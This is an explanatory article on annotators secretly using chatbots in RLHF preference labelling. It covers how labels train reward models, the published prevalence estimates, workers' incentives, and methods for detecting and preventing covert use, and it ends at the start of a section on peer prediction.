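# AI assistance and covert chatbot use in human preference annotation

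## What is preference annotation, and where can a model's judgement enter it?

Preference annotation means comparing a language model's answers to the same prompt and recording which one is better. Companies that build chatbots buy these comparisons in bulk because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. The person who compares the answers is called an annotator. The result is a preference label, which records that a person or a model judged one answer better than another.

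The labels are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns from them to score responses, and the chatbot is then trained to produce responses that score well. The labels no longer always reflect human judgement alone. In covert use, some annotators secretly consult a chatbot on work meant to be their own. In sanctioned assistance, some projects show annotators model-written suggestions or comments. In AI feedback, some projects openly have a model produce the labels instead of a person.

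### One item, from prompt to trained model

In an invented annotation item, a tenant tells a chatbot that her landlord has kept her deposit to pay for repainting, and asks whether he can do that. Response A is four sentences long. It says that the landlord usually pays for ordinary wear and that the rules differ from place to place, and it asks where she lives. Response B is longer and more confident, and it cites a section of a housing act that does not exist.

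An annotator opens the item in a dashboard. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI read the user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's responses. Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, an Italian account of the same project, adds that contractors must score each of four responses from 1 to 7, note at least three points where the responses meet or miss the expected behaviour, and justify their choice in writing. Other projects require less. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the most common instrument is a single scale running from "A much better" to "B much better", with or without a tie in the middle.

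In the tenant's case, the annotator picks A and writes that she could not find the law B cites. Much of this information often never reaches the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's early account of its data collection, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) discarded comparisons with the weakest degree of preference and treated all the others as equal. The reward model then receives only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

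The reward model starts as a language model. Engineers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number, and train it until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. The chatbot, which has already learned to follow instructions from written examples, then answers new prompts. The reward model scores these answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score higher. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes using 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and another 31,000, without human labels, for this last stage.

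Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so one annotator can produce 36 labels from a single prompt, and whatever influenced that person's ranking affects all of them. The pairs from one ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the data as if they were separate observations.

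### What the reward model assumes about a label

The standard way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each response a hidden strength, a positive number p, and sets the probability that a judge picks A over B at A's share of the total, p_A/(p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, so that the score r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength gives

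$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives Response A a score of 1.5 and Response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator prefers A. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability because only the difference matters. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the recorded label. If the label is A, this loss is 0.31. If it is B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the scores is about 2.7 times as strong. Labels that the model rated less likely therefore change the scores more, whether they come from a careful annotator who noticed something or from a careless one.

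The formula has no term for who made the label. It assumes that every label is a noisy reading of the same underlying strengths, and the training loss adds up the labels as though they were independent. Lambert points out that independence is doubtful even for honest work, because people's preferences shift as they label one item after another. The assumption is violated much more severely when many annotators consult the same chatbot.

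Some arithmetic on the deposit item shows why. Suppose 100 annotators judge it, 73 of whom would prefer A on their own, and a representative 30 of the 100 stop judging for themselves. If those 30 click at random, A still gets about 66 votes, and the score difference that fits the votes shrinks from 1 to 0.67. If all 30 ask the same chatbot and it picks B, A gets about 51 votes and the difference falls to almost zero. With 35 such annotators, B wins. Correlated errors, which several annotators share because the errors have a common source, can therefore reverse a preference, while random clicking on average can only weaken it. Real projects rarely collect 100 labels on one pair, so the damage would appear across many similar pairs.

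A bad label doesn't prove that an annotator used a chatbot. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, one contractor told Cox (2026) that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response.

### Who annotates, and how far they disagree unaided

Anthropic's 2022 annotators were crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers from Upwork. Early on, roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, and Bai and colleagues chose whom to keep by how well they wrote in conversation with the model, without checking their labels. OpenAI's InstructGPT team hired about 40 contractors, chose them with a screening test, and gave them detailed written instructions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, with three to five annotating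 each item. Commercial annotation now goes largely through professional workforces. The firm Mercor recruits people for their expertise, and one Project Lily worker reported earning more than $50 an hour.

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 two-way comparisons, a figure that Bai and colleagues themselves called poor. Two people choosing at random would agree on half. People often remember the 63% figure, but it is dated. The crowdworkers had received little instruction, and the researchers suspected that the subsample was unrepresentative. In the same year, OpenAI's screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

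Later figures are similar. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% agreement among people on 300 prompts. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but it is fair to expect 70% to 80% agreement among competent people working alone.

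Some of the disagreement comes from individual annotators changing their answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample was very small, and participants were judging which answer they would like to receive themselves, which probably varies more than their judgement on a question about a housing act.

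Models label more consistently than people do. In the *TaP* comparison, different language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. Models and people agreed around 80% of the time, and 90.33% in one case, which the paper takes as a sign that model labels reflect human preferences. That may be right for those prompts. Agreement among the models is weaker evidence, since systems built from similar data may have similar biases. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". An annotator who copies a chatbot can therefore look more reliable than an honest colleague, and a project that pays for consistency may reward the copying.

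### The routes in

Models normally write nearly all the responses that annotators compare. Developers want labels on text from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because the reward model will have to score that kind of text. The labels are still human as long as the annotator judges the responses herself.

About 54,000 of Anthropic's comparisons are a borderline case, because a preference model (that team's name for a reward model) chose which responses to show, usually from sixteen candidates, before a person decided between them. The team kept those comparisons as a separate part of the dataset.

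**Copying the choice.** The annotator pastes the tenant's question and both responses into a chatbot and asks which is better. The chatbot picks B because it is detailed and cites a statute, and the annotator clicks B. The project receives only a label, which has no prose style to reveal the chatbot's involvement, though the completion time may be suspiciously short. The chatbot's operator may hold a log of the exchange, but the project has no access to it. Projects commonly forbid this practice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* barred its annotators from using language-model tools, and Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit them.

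An annotator may choose between the responses herself but get help with a related task, and she may not think of this as cheating. She might ask a chatbot whether the section of law cited in Response B exists. If the chatbot wrongly confirms the citation, its error has determined the label even though she made the decision. She might have the responses translated, and then judge tone and fluency that come partly from the translation. Or she might choose Response A unaided and ask a chatbot to write up her reason, which leaves the label unaffected unless the draft changes her mind.

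An internal document that Cox obtained, written for contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects, prohibits even Grammarly and AI translation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* encouraged annotators to check facts with web searches, but searching is now hard to separate from using AI because search engines show model-written answers above their results.

Here too, only the annotator knows whether a chatbot was involved, but a written reason may leave a record, because a reviewer can find its vocabulary and punctuation suspicious. That record is misleading. A reason polished by a chatbot looks suspicious even if the annotator chose honestly, while a choice copied from a chatbot looks honest if the annotator adds a few words of their own. The content of a reason also reveals little about how the annotator decided. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to sort annotators'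 written justifications and found that 90.1% mentioned helpfulness, correctness and similar qualities, while only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes this to its instructions to annotators. But people can be swayed by style without writing it down, and a chatbot asked to defend either response would presumably mention the same qualities.

A project can show annotators a suggested label, evidence, or a critique, which is a model-written text that points out flaws in a response. A critique might correctly state that the section cited in Response B does not appear in the act. It might also wrongly state that Response A fails to answer the question, and people often go along with such prompts despite contrary evidence in front of them. Both the annotator and the project know about the assistance, and the project can keep a complete record of it by saving which text appeared, who saw it,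 and whether they had made a first choice beforehand. If the project publishes only the final labels, anyone who later trains on them cannot tell which judgements were assisted.

**Replacing the annotator.** With AI feedback, a model receives the prompt, the two responses and a set of instructions, and returns the choice. This is attractive because it is much cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. The project's staff know exactly how each label was produced and can store the model's name and instructions with it, so in principle this method leaves the best record of all.

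Many projects now combine human and model annotation. In hybridization, each item goes to whichever is expected to judge it better, and usually the model labels most items while people label the hard ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used human curation to guide a model's labelling, and found that the guided labels matched a human-verified set more closely than the model's unguided labels did. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest commercial systems is unknown outside the companies. As of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

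## How common is secret chatbot use among annotators?

Nobody appears to have published a rate for covert chatbot use in preference annotation. The closest measurements come from crowdworkers writing short texts, with estimates ranging from under 10% to over 80%. Contractors on commercial projects describe the practice as common, and their employers dismiss people for it, but neither group has given a count.

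### Two measurements from the summer of 2023

*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) tested whether Mechanical Turk workers were using ChatGPT about half a year after its public release. The researchers reran a 2019 task in which workers summarised abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The original experiment studied how information gets lost when people pass a message along, so it needed summaries written by people. The researchers also had the 2019 summaries, which nobody could have written with ChatGPT.

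In the 2023 study, each worker received an abstract of about 2,000 characters and had to condense it into roughly 100 words. Workers earned $1 per summary for an estimated four minutes of work, or $15 an hour. The instructions said that some summaries would be checked by hand, but did not mention chatbots. Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries, and 46 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

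Ready-made detectors were not accurate enough to sort these summaries. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT. So they trained their own classifier, a small language model that outputs the probability that a text is synthetic. They trained it on human writing, consisting of the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from 2019, and on 320 summaries that ChatGPT produced when prompted with the workers' instructions. The classifier was right on 99% of summaries held back from training, and on 97% when the abstracts were also absent from its training data.

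The well-known estimate of 33–46% comes from applying two cut-offs to the same 46 summaries. With a cut-off of 50% probability of being synthetic, 21 summaries (46%) count as synthetic, and with a cut-off of 98%, 15 (33%) do. The sampling error is larger than this range, which people sometimes mistake for a margin of error. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval is 20% to 45% at the strict cut-off and 31% to 61% at the loose one.

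The classifier did not use keystroke data, although the paper's abstract describes the method as a combination of keystroke detection and text classification. The researchers used the keystrokes afterwards to check the classifier's decisions. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier marked all five as human. This is reassuring but very weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in twenty. The second check is more useful. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, and many had pasted pieces of the abstract they were summarizing. But 13 of the pasted summaries shared hardly any wording with that abstract, so most of their pasted text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of those 13.

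On 3 July 2023, about a month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that mostly serves academic researchers. The preprint by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, reports a sample of 168 workers paid £9 an hour. The published version reports 161 workers but the same estimates of LLM use. Counting every summary the classifier scored above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the classifier's probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often it was right, gave 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the classifier's error rates gave 35.4%. All three figures rest on the same classifier, so their closeness mainly shows that the choice of calculation makes little difference.

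Here too, the researchers compared the classifier's results with whether people had copied and pasted text. It flagged 55% of the summaries by people who had and 9% of the others. Some of that 9% may have come from people who retyped a chatbot's answer, or used a chatbot and then wrote in their own words. If the 9% were all false alarms, and false alarms were equally common among people who pasted, the true share of chatbot users would be nearer 27%.

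Three weeks later, Veselovsky and colleagues ran the task again with 720 workers to test ways of preventing chatbot use. About 80 of them worked under no restrictions, and estimates of chatbot use in this group varied widely. The classifier estimated 27.6%, while 15.8% of the workers said afterwards that they had used ChatGPT. Strict signs, such as an impossibly fast finish or stray text from ChatGPT's web page, identified 10.9%. Across the whole experiment, strict signs flagged 31 workers, only 11 of whom admitted using ChatGPT. Another 31 admitted using it although neither the classifier nor the strict signs had flagged them. Surveys that rely on workers' admissions therefore probably underestimate chatbot use.

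Both studies suggest that about a third of workers used a chatbot in the summer of 2023, for a tedious writing task that chatbots do well. Neither research team had told workers in these prevalence samples to avoid chatbots, so those who used one broke no stated rule. *Prevalence and Prevention* warns against treating use as cheating, and asks whether spellchecked text would count as synthetic too. Commercial annotation projects usually do prohibit chatbots, which may lower the rate of use and certainly gives workers a reason to hide it.

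### Later figures

Later estimates don't form a trend. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones that might collect data on them, using multiple-choice and written questions (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They counted someone as a suspected chatbot user if at least one written answer seemed to be written by or with the help of a language model. Records of copying and pasting were their most dependable sign. Suspected use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The five-minute survey paid $1.25 on both platforms, so a difference in pay cannot explain the gap.

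In 2023 the two platforms had looked fairly similar. Prolific may have improved since then while Mechanical Turk got worse, but the tasks were also different. Writing a few sentences of opinion about drones takes much less effort than summarizing a clinical trial, so a Prolific worker has less reason to ask for help. The figure for Mechanical Turk is also uncertain. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a chatbot, some of the pasted text may have come from elsewhere, and the platform had trouble with careless and fraudulent answers long before chatbots existed. Still, Xu and Malkin had admitted only workers with an approval rate above 98%, so a good reputation on the platform did not guarantee unaided work.

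Other estimates that Xu and Malkin collect from the literature fall between these extremes. In one online survey, 34% of participants said they had used a language model. A comparison of texts suggested that models had written about 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys since ChatGPT's release, and a similar method gave about 21% for people in focus groups. Another team saw up to 45% of participants copy or paste something, which is better treated as an upper limit on chatbot use. In a different team's interviews with 17 study participants, people said they used chatbots to polish answers they had written themselves. None of the percentages separates this kind of polishing from having a chatbot write the whole answer.

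*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 people, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. A hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, and 44 of those had noticed answers written by a model. This figure counts researchers rather than answers, so a researcher who found two suspicious answers in a thousand counts the same as one who found five hundred. Many of the other 56 may have missed model-written answers or never looked for them. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, the share who had noticed them rose to 60%. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, which had not asked them to refrain.

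### Reports from commercial projects

The reporting on commercial work covers tasks much closer to preference annotation than any of these studies do, but it is much less exact. Cox, writing for 404 Media in September 2026, obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, such projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. One contractor told him that people use AI "all the time" and lose their places for it all the time, and that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three said companies had dismissed people for using AI.

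One of the contractors had used AI and showed Cox what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told him they had needed "a little boost" and that the job had given them no joy or sense of contributing to society. Contractors also post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether AI wrote them, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

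We can't estimate a rate from this evidence. People post an example because it already looks suspicious, and the colleagues who reply are guessing. Dismissals don't give a rate either. Suppose a project dismissed 100 of its 10,000 contractors for using chatbots. That number would fit equally well if reviewers had caught half of 200 users or one in fifty of 5,000. Cox's sources do establish that covert use happens on projects that supply data for a leading chatbot, that it happens often enough for employers to have a routine for handling it, and that at least one person who lost the work admits to it.

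Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox in a statement that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and removes people from a project as soon as it confirms that they have used AI to complete a task. This policy covers only confirmed cases, and the statement does not include the number of people removed.

New Scientist interviewed AI trainers in June 2026, and HuffPost Greece gives a detailed account of the interviews. A worker with the pseudonym Alice said that secret chatbot use is very widespread. She said every company she had worked for had clear rules against it and visibly tried to catch people. She believed the companies cared but didn't think they could stop it. She said she feels no guilt. The forum user Infrapink posted the English wording, in which she says that "only the sloppiest of users" get caught.

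Bob, who worked for the training platform Outlier, used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job finding others who did the same. He reviewed screenshots that a monitoring tool took of workers' desktops at random moments. Some people had ChatGPT open in another tab, and some had folders whose names revealed their AI use. He also said that management alternated between mildly tolerating AI use and banning it outright. Carol, a third worker, first used a model to check her work for mistakes. Many of her projects now involve inventing scenarios, and she uses one model to help write the scenario and another to help make the accompanying files.

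These accounts come from a handful of people, and the selection almost certainly favours those who use chatbots, because a journalist looking for a story about AI trainers who cheat has little reason to quote someone who does the work unaided. Alice's estimate of how widespread the practice is carries some weight because she has worked for several companies, but people who break a rule may also overestimate how many others break it. The work described is also only partly the same as preference annotation, in which annotators choose between two responses. HuffPost Greece describes conversations and tests for chatbots, and Carol's scenarios are writing tasks.

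### Why an annotator would do it

The simplest incentive to use a chatbot is to save time. In the Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using ChatGPT finished in 21.9% less time than those who did not. If a task pays a fixed sum, finishing that much faster raises hourly earnings by about 28%. The time saved could easily be larger on a task with more reading.

Commercial projects often pay by the hour, but some also limit the time for each task, which gives annotators a reason to hurry. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelance communications expert says her client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the workforce on the project tripled. An AI trainer writing in The Spinoff describes a milder case in which her hourly rate fell from $40 to $35, and the company then shortened the time paid at the full rate and added some extra time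 at barely the minimum wage.

Such a time limit may exist to stop people from padding their hours, but it makes honest work on difficult items the worst-paid option. Suppose an annotator has 20 minutes to compare two long answers at $40 an hour, so the item pays about $13, but a careful comparison takes 30 minutes. Under the terms Bianet describes, she risks getting nothing if she does it carefully. She can finish on time by skimming, guessing, or pasting both answers into a chatbot. The chatbot's verdict will often look more defensible than a guess, particularly if she has to explain her choice.

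Pay varies widely. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces a Guardian article reporting that people who rate Google's AI for the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 or $21 an hour, depending on the role. In the United Kingdom, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found Outlier advertising work below the legal minimum of £12.21 an hour, with pay that could be even lower during initial training. Project Lily paid over $50 an hour, so money was evidently not the main complaint there. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* quotes a reviewer who called the work "very rote", done under guidelines that keep changing and often contradict themselves.

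Contradictory guidelines can also lead annotators to use chatbots because they are afraid of getting something wrong. Carol told New Scientist that she started using a model to check her work against the project's guidelines because she was terrified of having no income. After that, it was easier to put everything through the model. Her account suggests that strict quality control could encourage covert use, even by someone trying to do the job properly. In China, according to Australia's ADM+S Centre, data-labelling companies often pay only once a task has passed a set standard, so a rejected answer means hours of unpaid work. An annotator paid this way may think a chatbot's answer is more likely to pass than her own.

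Workers on insecure contracts risk more with each mistake. The Spinoff's writer found one morning that a colleague had lost her place and her Slack account without warning, and the writer herself moved from project to project. Alice argues that companies that want quality data should offer quality contracts. Instead, she says, they pay struggling people very little for as short a time as possible and drop them when a project ends. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists similar complaints, including unpaid training, waits for work, unclear evaluation metrics and time pressure.

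The firms also have a fair complaint, because they are paying for a person's judgement and the contract forbids chatbots. A client could buy a model's opinion for less than a cent. Better pay would not necessarily solve the problem, since Xu and Malkin found very different behaviour on two platforms for the same pay. But companies can improve working conditions, and one that changes the guidelines weekly, cuts the time allowed and ends projects overnight gives its annotators little reason to protect the quality of its data.

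Some annotators probably also use chatbots because they find it hard to write in English, though the evidence is thin. An annotator can read English well enough to see which answer is better and still dread writing three paragraphs about it. Cox found a ban that specifically named Grammarly and AI translation, which suggests that some annotators were tempted to use them. A ban on all AI forbids the help such an annotator needs with writing, as well as help that would corrupt her choice of answer.

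Finally, the risk of punishment is often low. Bob's managers wavered about whether to enforce the ban, and academic projects are not much stricter. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen model-written answers. Of these, 38.6% rejected the submissions and 38.6% blocked the workers, but 29.5% took no action. Some of that leniency is reasonable, since a researcher who is not sure that a worker used a chatbot may not want to refuse their pay.

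### From summaries to preference labels

The measured tasks all involve writing text, whereas a preference label may be a single click, which gives annotators much less reason to use a chatbot. ChatGPT can save several minutes on a summary of a medical abstract. To use it for a quick comparison, an annotator has to copy the prompt and both responses into another window and read the verdict, and in that time she could have skimmed the responses and chosen. If she only wants to finish, clicking at random is even faster. For short items that require no written reason, covert use may well be rarer than a third.

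A chatbot can save annotators more time on long or technical items. Comparing two research reports or two large pieces of code can take half an hour, while a chatbot gives an opinion in seconds. Some projects, such as Project Lily, also ask for written reasons, which a chatbot can draft. On work like this, the time saved could match or exceed what the 2023 summarisers gained. Copying from a chatbot therefore probably saves the most time on the items that most need a careful human reader, although nobody has tested this.

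Using a chatbot has also become easier since 2023. *Prevalence and Prevention* already mentioned tools that send text to a model as soon as the user selects it, with no copying, and predicted that crowdworkers would soon use models for multiple-choice questions if they weren't already. Xu and Malkin found no participant using a browser agent, a program that reads web pages and clicks on them for its user, but they collected their data before such agents were generally available. A browser agent could fill in a preference item without the annotator reading either response.

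*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) is the closest thing to a study of copied labels, and it also covers written reviews. But the researchers created the contaminated labels themselves, using five language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, to label the datasets so that they could test a method on them. The results show how well the method works, but not how many real annotators copy.

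Even a reliable count of chatbot users would not show how many labels were affected. In the Mechanical Turk study, nearly everyone wrote one summary, so the share of workers who used a chatbot was almost the same as the share of summaries affected. Annotation work is divided much less evenly. About 20 people made most of Anthropic's early comparisons, or roughly 4% each if they contributed equally. If four of them had copied every choice from a chatbot, about 16% of the choices in the dataset would have come from a chatbot, but that share could have been close to zero if they had only used it to polish their written reasons.

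## Can secret use be detected or prevented?

Projects can catch some covert use when annotators have to explain their choices in writing, but a bare click on A or B gives them almost nothing to examine. In an experiment with 720 crowdworkers, the strictest combinations of banning chatbots and making them awkward to use cut estimated use by a little over 40%, but about one worker in six still appeared to be using a model. For bare choices, one promising method compares each annotator's answers with other people's and with a model's. Its inventors tested it on simulated annotators who copied every answer from a model, but real annotators may copy only some.

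### Written reasons and bare choices

Text detectors work by combining many weak signals from the writer's choices of words, punctuation and sentence structure, which language models make more uniformly than people do. A preference label records only a single choice between A and B, and the label is the same whether the annotator copied it from a chatbot or chose it independently.

Even with prose, detectors are better at estimating how much of a dataset came from models than at judging one person. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* compared its own classifier with GPTZero. On the first Prolific sample, GPTZero marked 28.5% of summaries as synthetic, fairly close to the classifier's 33.3%. But in a later experiment, the two programs disagreed about roughly one summary in seven. Errors like these partly cancel out in a total, but a worker could still lose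 her job over one of them.

That classifier's makers could also train it on the human summaries from 2019, and few annotation projects have anything similar. Velutharambath and colleagues reviewed the research on detection and concluded that nobody can yet reliably tell unaided answers from assisted ones in crowdsourced text. Existing detectors do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and worse still on text that a person and a model wrote together, such as a reason that an annotator drafted and then had a chatbot tidy up.

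Cox quotes an internal document for reviewers on OpenAI projects that forbids GPTZero and every other AI detection tool because "They are not reliable." Reviewers must instead rely on their own reading and look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work, following the instruction to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They must also keep their reasons for suspicion from the annotator, since people can hide AI use more easily once they know what reviewers look for. This secrecy makes sense for enforcement, but it means that an annotator who wrote every word herself cannot know what she has to rebut.

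Human reviewers may well do better than GPTZero on work they know, but their judgment that something reads like AI is also a form of detection, and it has no published error rate. Academic researchers also rely mainly on their own judgment. Of the 44 in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues who had noticed model-written answers, 28 relied on writing style, 28 on unusually fast completion, and five on an automated detector. Nine found out because workers told them.

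Speed is one of the few signs of chatbot use that also applies when annotators only pick a response and write nothing. But a fast answer is mostly a sign of haste, and clicking at random is faster than asking a chatbot. The cause hardly matters if a project wants to discard both random and chatbot-made labels, but it does matter if the project wants to know how far its data leans toward one model's preferences.

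Some platforms therefore watch how people work. Prolific offers checks that look for behaviour such as pasting in a chatbot's answer and don't analyse the text itself. In the company's announcement, *Introducing authenticity checks*, Haycraft Mee (2026) claims 98.7% precision for AI-written free text, meaning that 98.7% of the answers the tool flagged were AI-written. Precision depends on the share of AI-written answers in the test. If half the test answers were AI-written, precision would fall to about 89% in a study where only one in ten were, and about one accusation in nine would be false.

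Prolific advises researchers not to use these checks in studies with no free-text answers or only very short ones. But its AI Task Builder turns them on by default for every study, so a project that collects only A-or-B choices could have them running and get no protection from them. Prolific has a separate check for fully automated agents, which covers all question types and which the company says was 100% accurate in testing. That check is meant to detect programs that fill in a study on their own, not people who read a chatbot's answer before clicking.

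### Requests and hurdles

If detection is this weak, preventing covert use is more attractive. *Prevalence and Prevention* tested two approaches, asking workers not to use models and making models harder to use. On 23 July 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine groups and paid them £10 an hour to summarise a medical abstract.

A third of the workers received no request about AI. Another third read an indirect one, which explained that the researchers wanted the "best human generated responses possible" and asked workers to use their own words. The rest read a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring for them. Each third was then split three ways. Some workers had no hurdle, some saw the abstract as an image, and some could not copy and paste. The classifier gave these estimates of model use:

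| | No hurdle | Abstract as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each group had only about 80 people, so the estimates for individual groups are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21.0% to 34.6% for workers with no restrictions, and from 11.9% to 20.3% for those given a direct request and an image. Averages across rows and columns are less uncertain. The direct request lowered estimated use by about 6 percentage points, the image by nearly 8 and the block on pasting by 7. The indirect request lowered it by only 2, which could easily be chance. Because the direct request came with a warning about monitoring, the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from that of the warning.

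When there was no hurdle, directly asking workers not to use a model cut the share who admitted using one from 15.8% to 3.0%, but the classifier's estimate of use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The researchers had promised that an honest answer would not affect anyone's pay or account. The groups were small, so the comparison is rough, but the request seems to have changed what people admitted more than what they did. A project that bans chatbots and then surveys its annotators could easily conclude that the ban had worked, even if use had barely fallen.

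Hurdles can also hide evidence of model use. One of the experiment's strict signs of ChatGPT use was a trace left in pasted text, which cannot appear when pasting is disabled. Among workers who received a direct request and could not paste, the strict signs identified nobody, yet 9.1% admitted using a model. Hurdles also seem to make speed a weaker sign. According to the published version, workers who used models did not finish significantly faster than the rest once a hurdle was in place. This helps prevention, because saving time is a large part of the temptation, but it makes completion time less useful for detection.

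Estimated use was still about 16% under the strictest conditions. Some of that is probably false alarms, since the classifier had also flagged 9% of the people in the earlier sample who pasted nothing, so the measures probably worked better than the table suggests. But showing the instructions as an image relied on chatbots being unable to read images, and ChatGPT gained that ability while the researchers were writing up the experiment. Prolific still recommends using a screenshot, which may deter a few people, but there is little reason to expect it to work as well as it did in July 2023.

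A ban can also make honest workers' output worse. The direct request reduced the share of the abstract's essential terms that appeared in the summaries by 5.8%, and the researchers suspect that workers became wary of reusing the abstract's wording. Something similar could happen in preference annotation. An annotator who wants to check Response B's citation needs to copy the name of the act into a search engine. If the project blocks copying and warns annotators that they are being monitored, she may decide not to check and miss that the cited section of law is invented.

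Many researchers use the same measures without knowing how much they help. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 31 of the 44 respondents who had seen model-written answers had taken precautions beforehand. Twenty-one had warned workers and ten had disabled copying and pasting. These measures did not stop every case, but it is hard to judge from this how well they work, because anyone whose precautions had worked perfectly would not be among the 44. Respondents also recommended short, meaningful tasks with fair pay, and one preferred a small in-house group whose answers they could check at random. These remedies address the reasons for copying but cost more.

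### Looking for a model in the choices

When annotators submit only their choices, those choices are the only evidence of whether they used a model. One choice reveals very little, but a pattern may emerge over the hundreds that an annotator makes. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program can recognise a model from its scores alone. They took human judgements from four datasets and collected judgements on the same material from a range of language models. One of the datasets was HelpSteer3, in which people compare two responses on a scale from −3 to 3.

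Two ordinary text classifiers, trained on these comparisons in groups of four, reached F1 scores of 50.9% and 54.5%, when guessing would give about 50%. F1 combines the share of model-made groups that a classifier catches with the share of the groups it flags that are model-made. Giving the classifiers the two responses as well did not help. The same classifiers scored 98.1% on HelpSteer2, where each response gets separate ratings for several qualities, because people and models combine such ratings differently, and a single preference contains no such pattern.

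Li and colleagues then built a detector that measures features of the responses, such as length, complexity, polish and confident tone. Models tend to favour these features more consistently than people do. In the deposit example, choosing the long, confident Response B fits this pattern. One such choice is weak evidence of chatbot use because plenty of people like confident answers, but sixteen together are stronger evidence. The detector's F1 score on HelpSteer3 rose from 63.9% for one judgement to 85.0% for groups of sixteen.

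Detection also depends on the rating scale. When the researchers merged "slightly better" and "much better" into a choice of A or B, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%, not far above guessing. A project therefore has a reason to record how strongly annotators prefer a response, even if it discards that information before training the reward model.

On HelpSteer2, however, detection fell from 99.8% to 66.9% when the judgements came from a mixture of models. Models that rank higher on LMArena, where the public votes between chatbots, were also harder to tell from human judges. The most capable chatbots, which annotators have most reason to consult, are therefore probably among the hardest to detect. The detector also has to learn from known examples of human and model judgements on similar material, but a project that suspects its annotators may not know which of its labels are human.

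### Peer prediction

Some of the surveyed researchers became suspicious because different workers gave very similar answers. Agreement is harder to interpret with preference labels, since honest annotators are expected to agree fairly often. A project needs a way to tell whether annotators agree because they read the responses or because they used the same shortcut.

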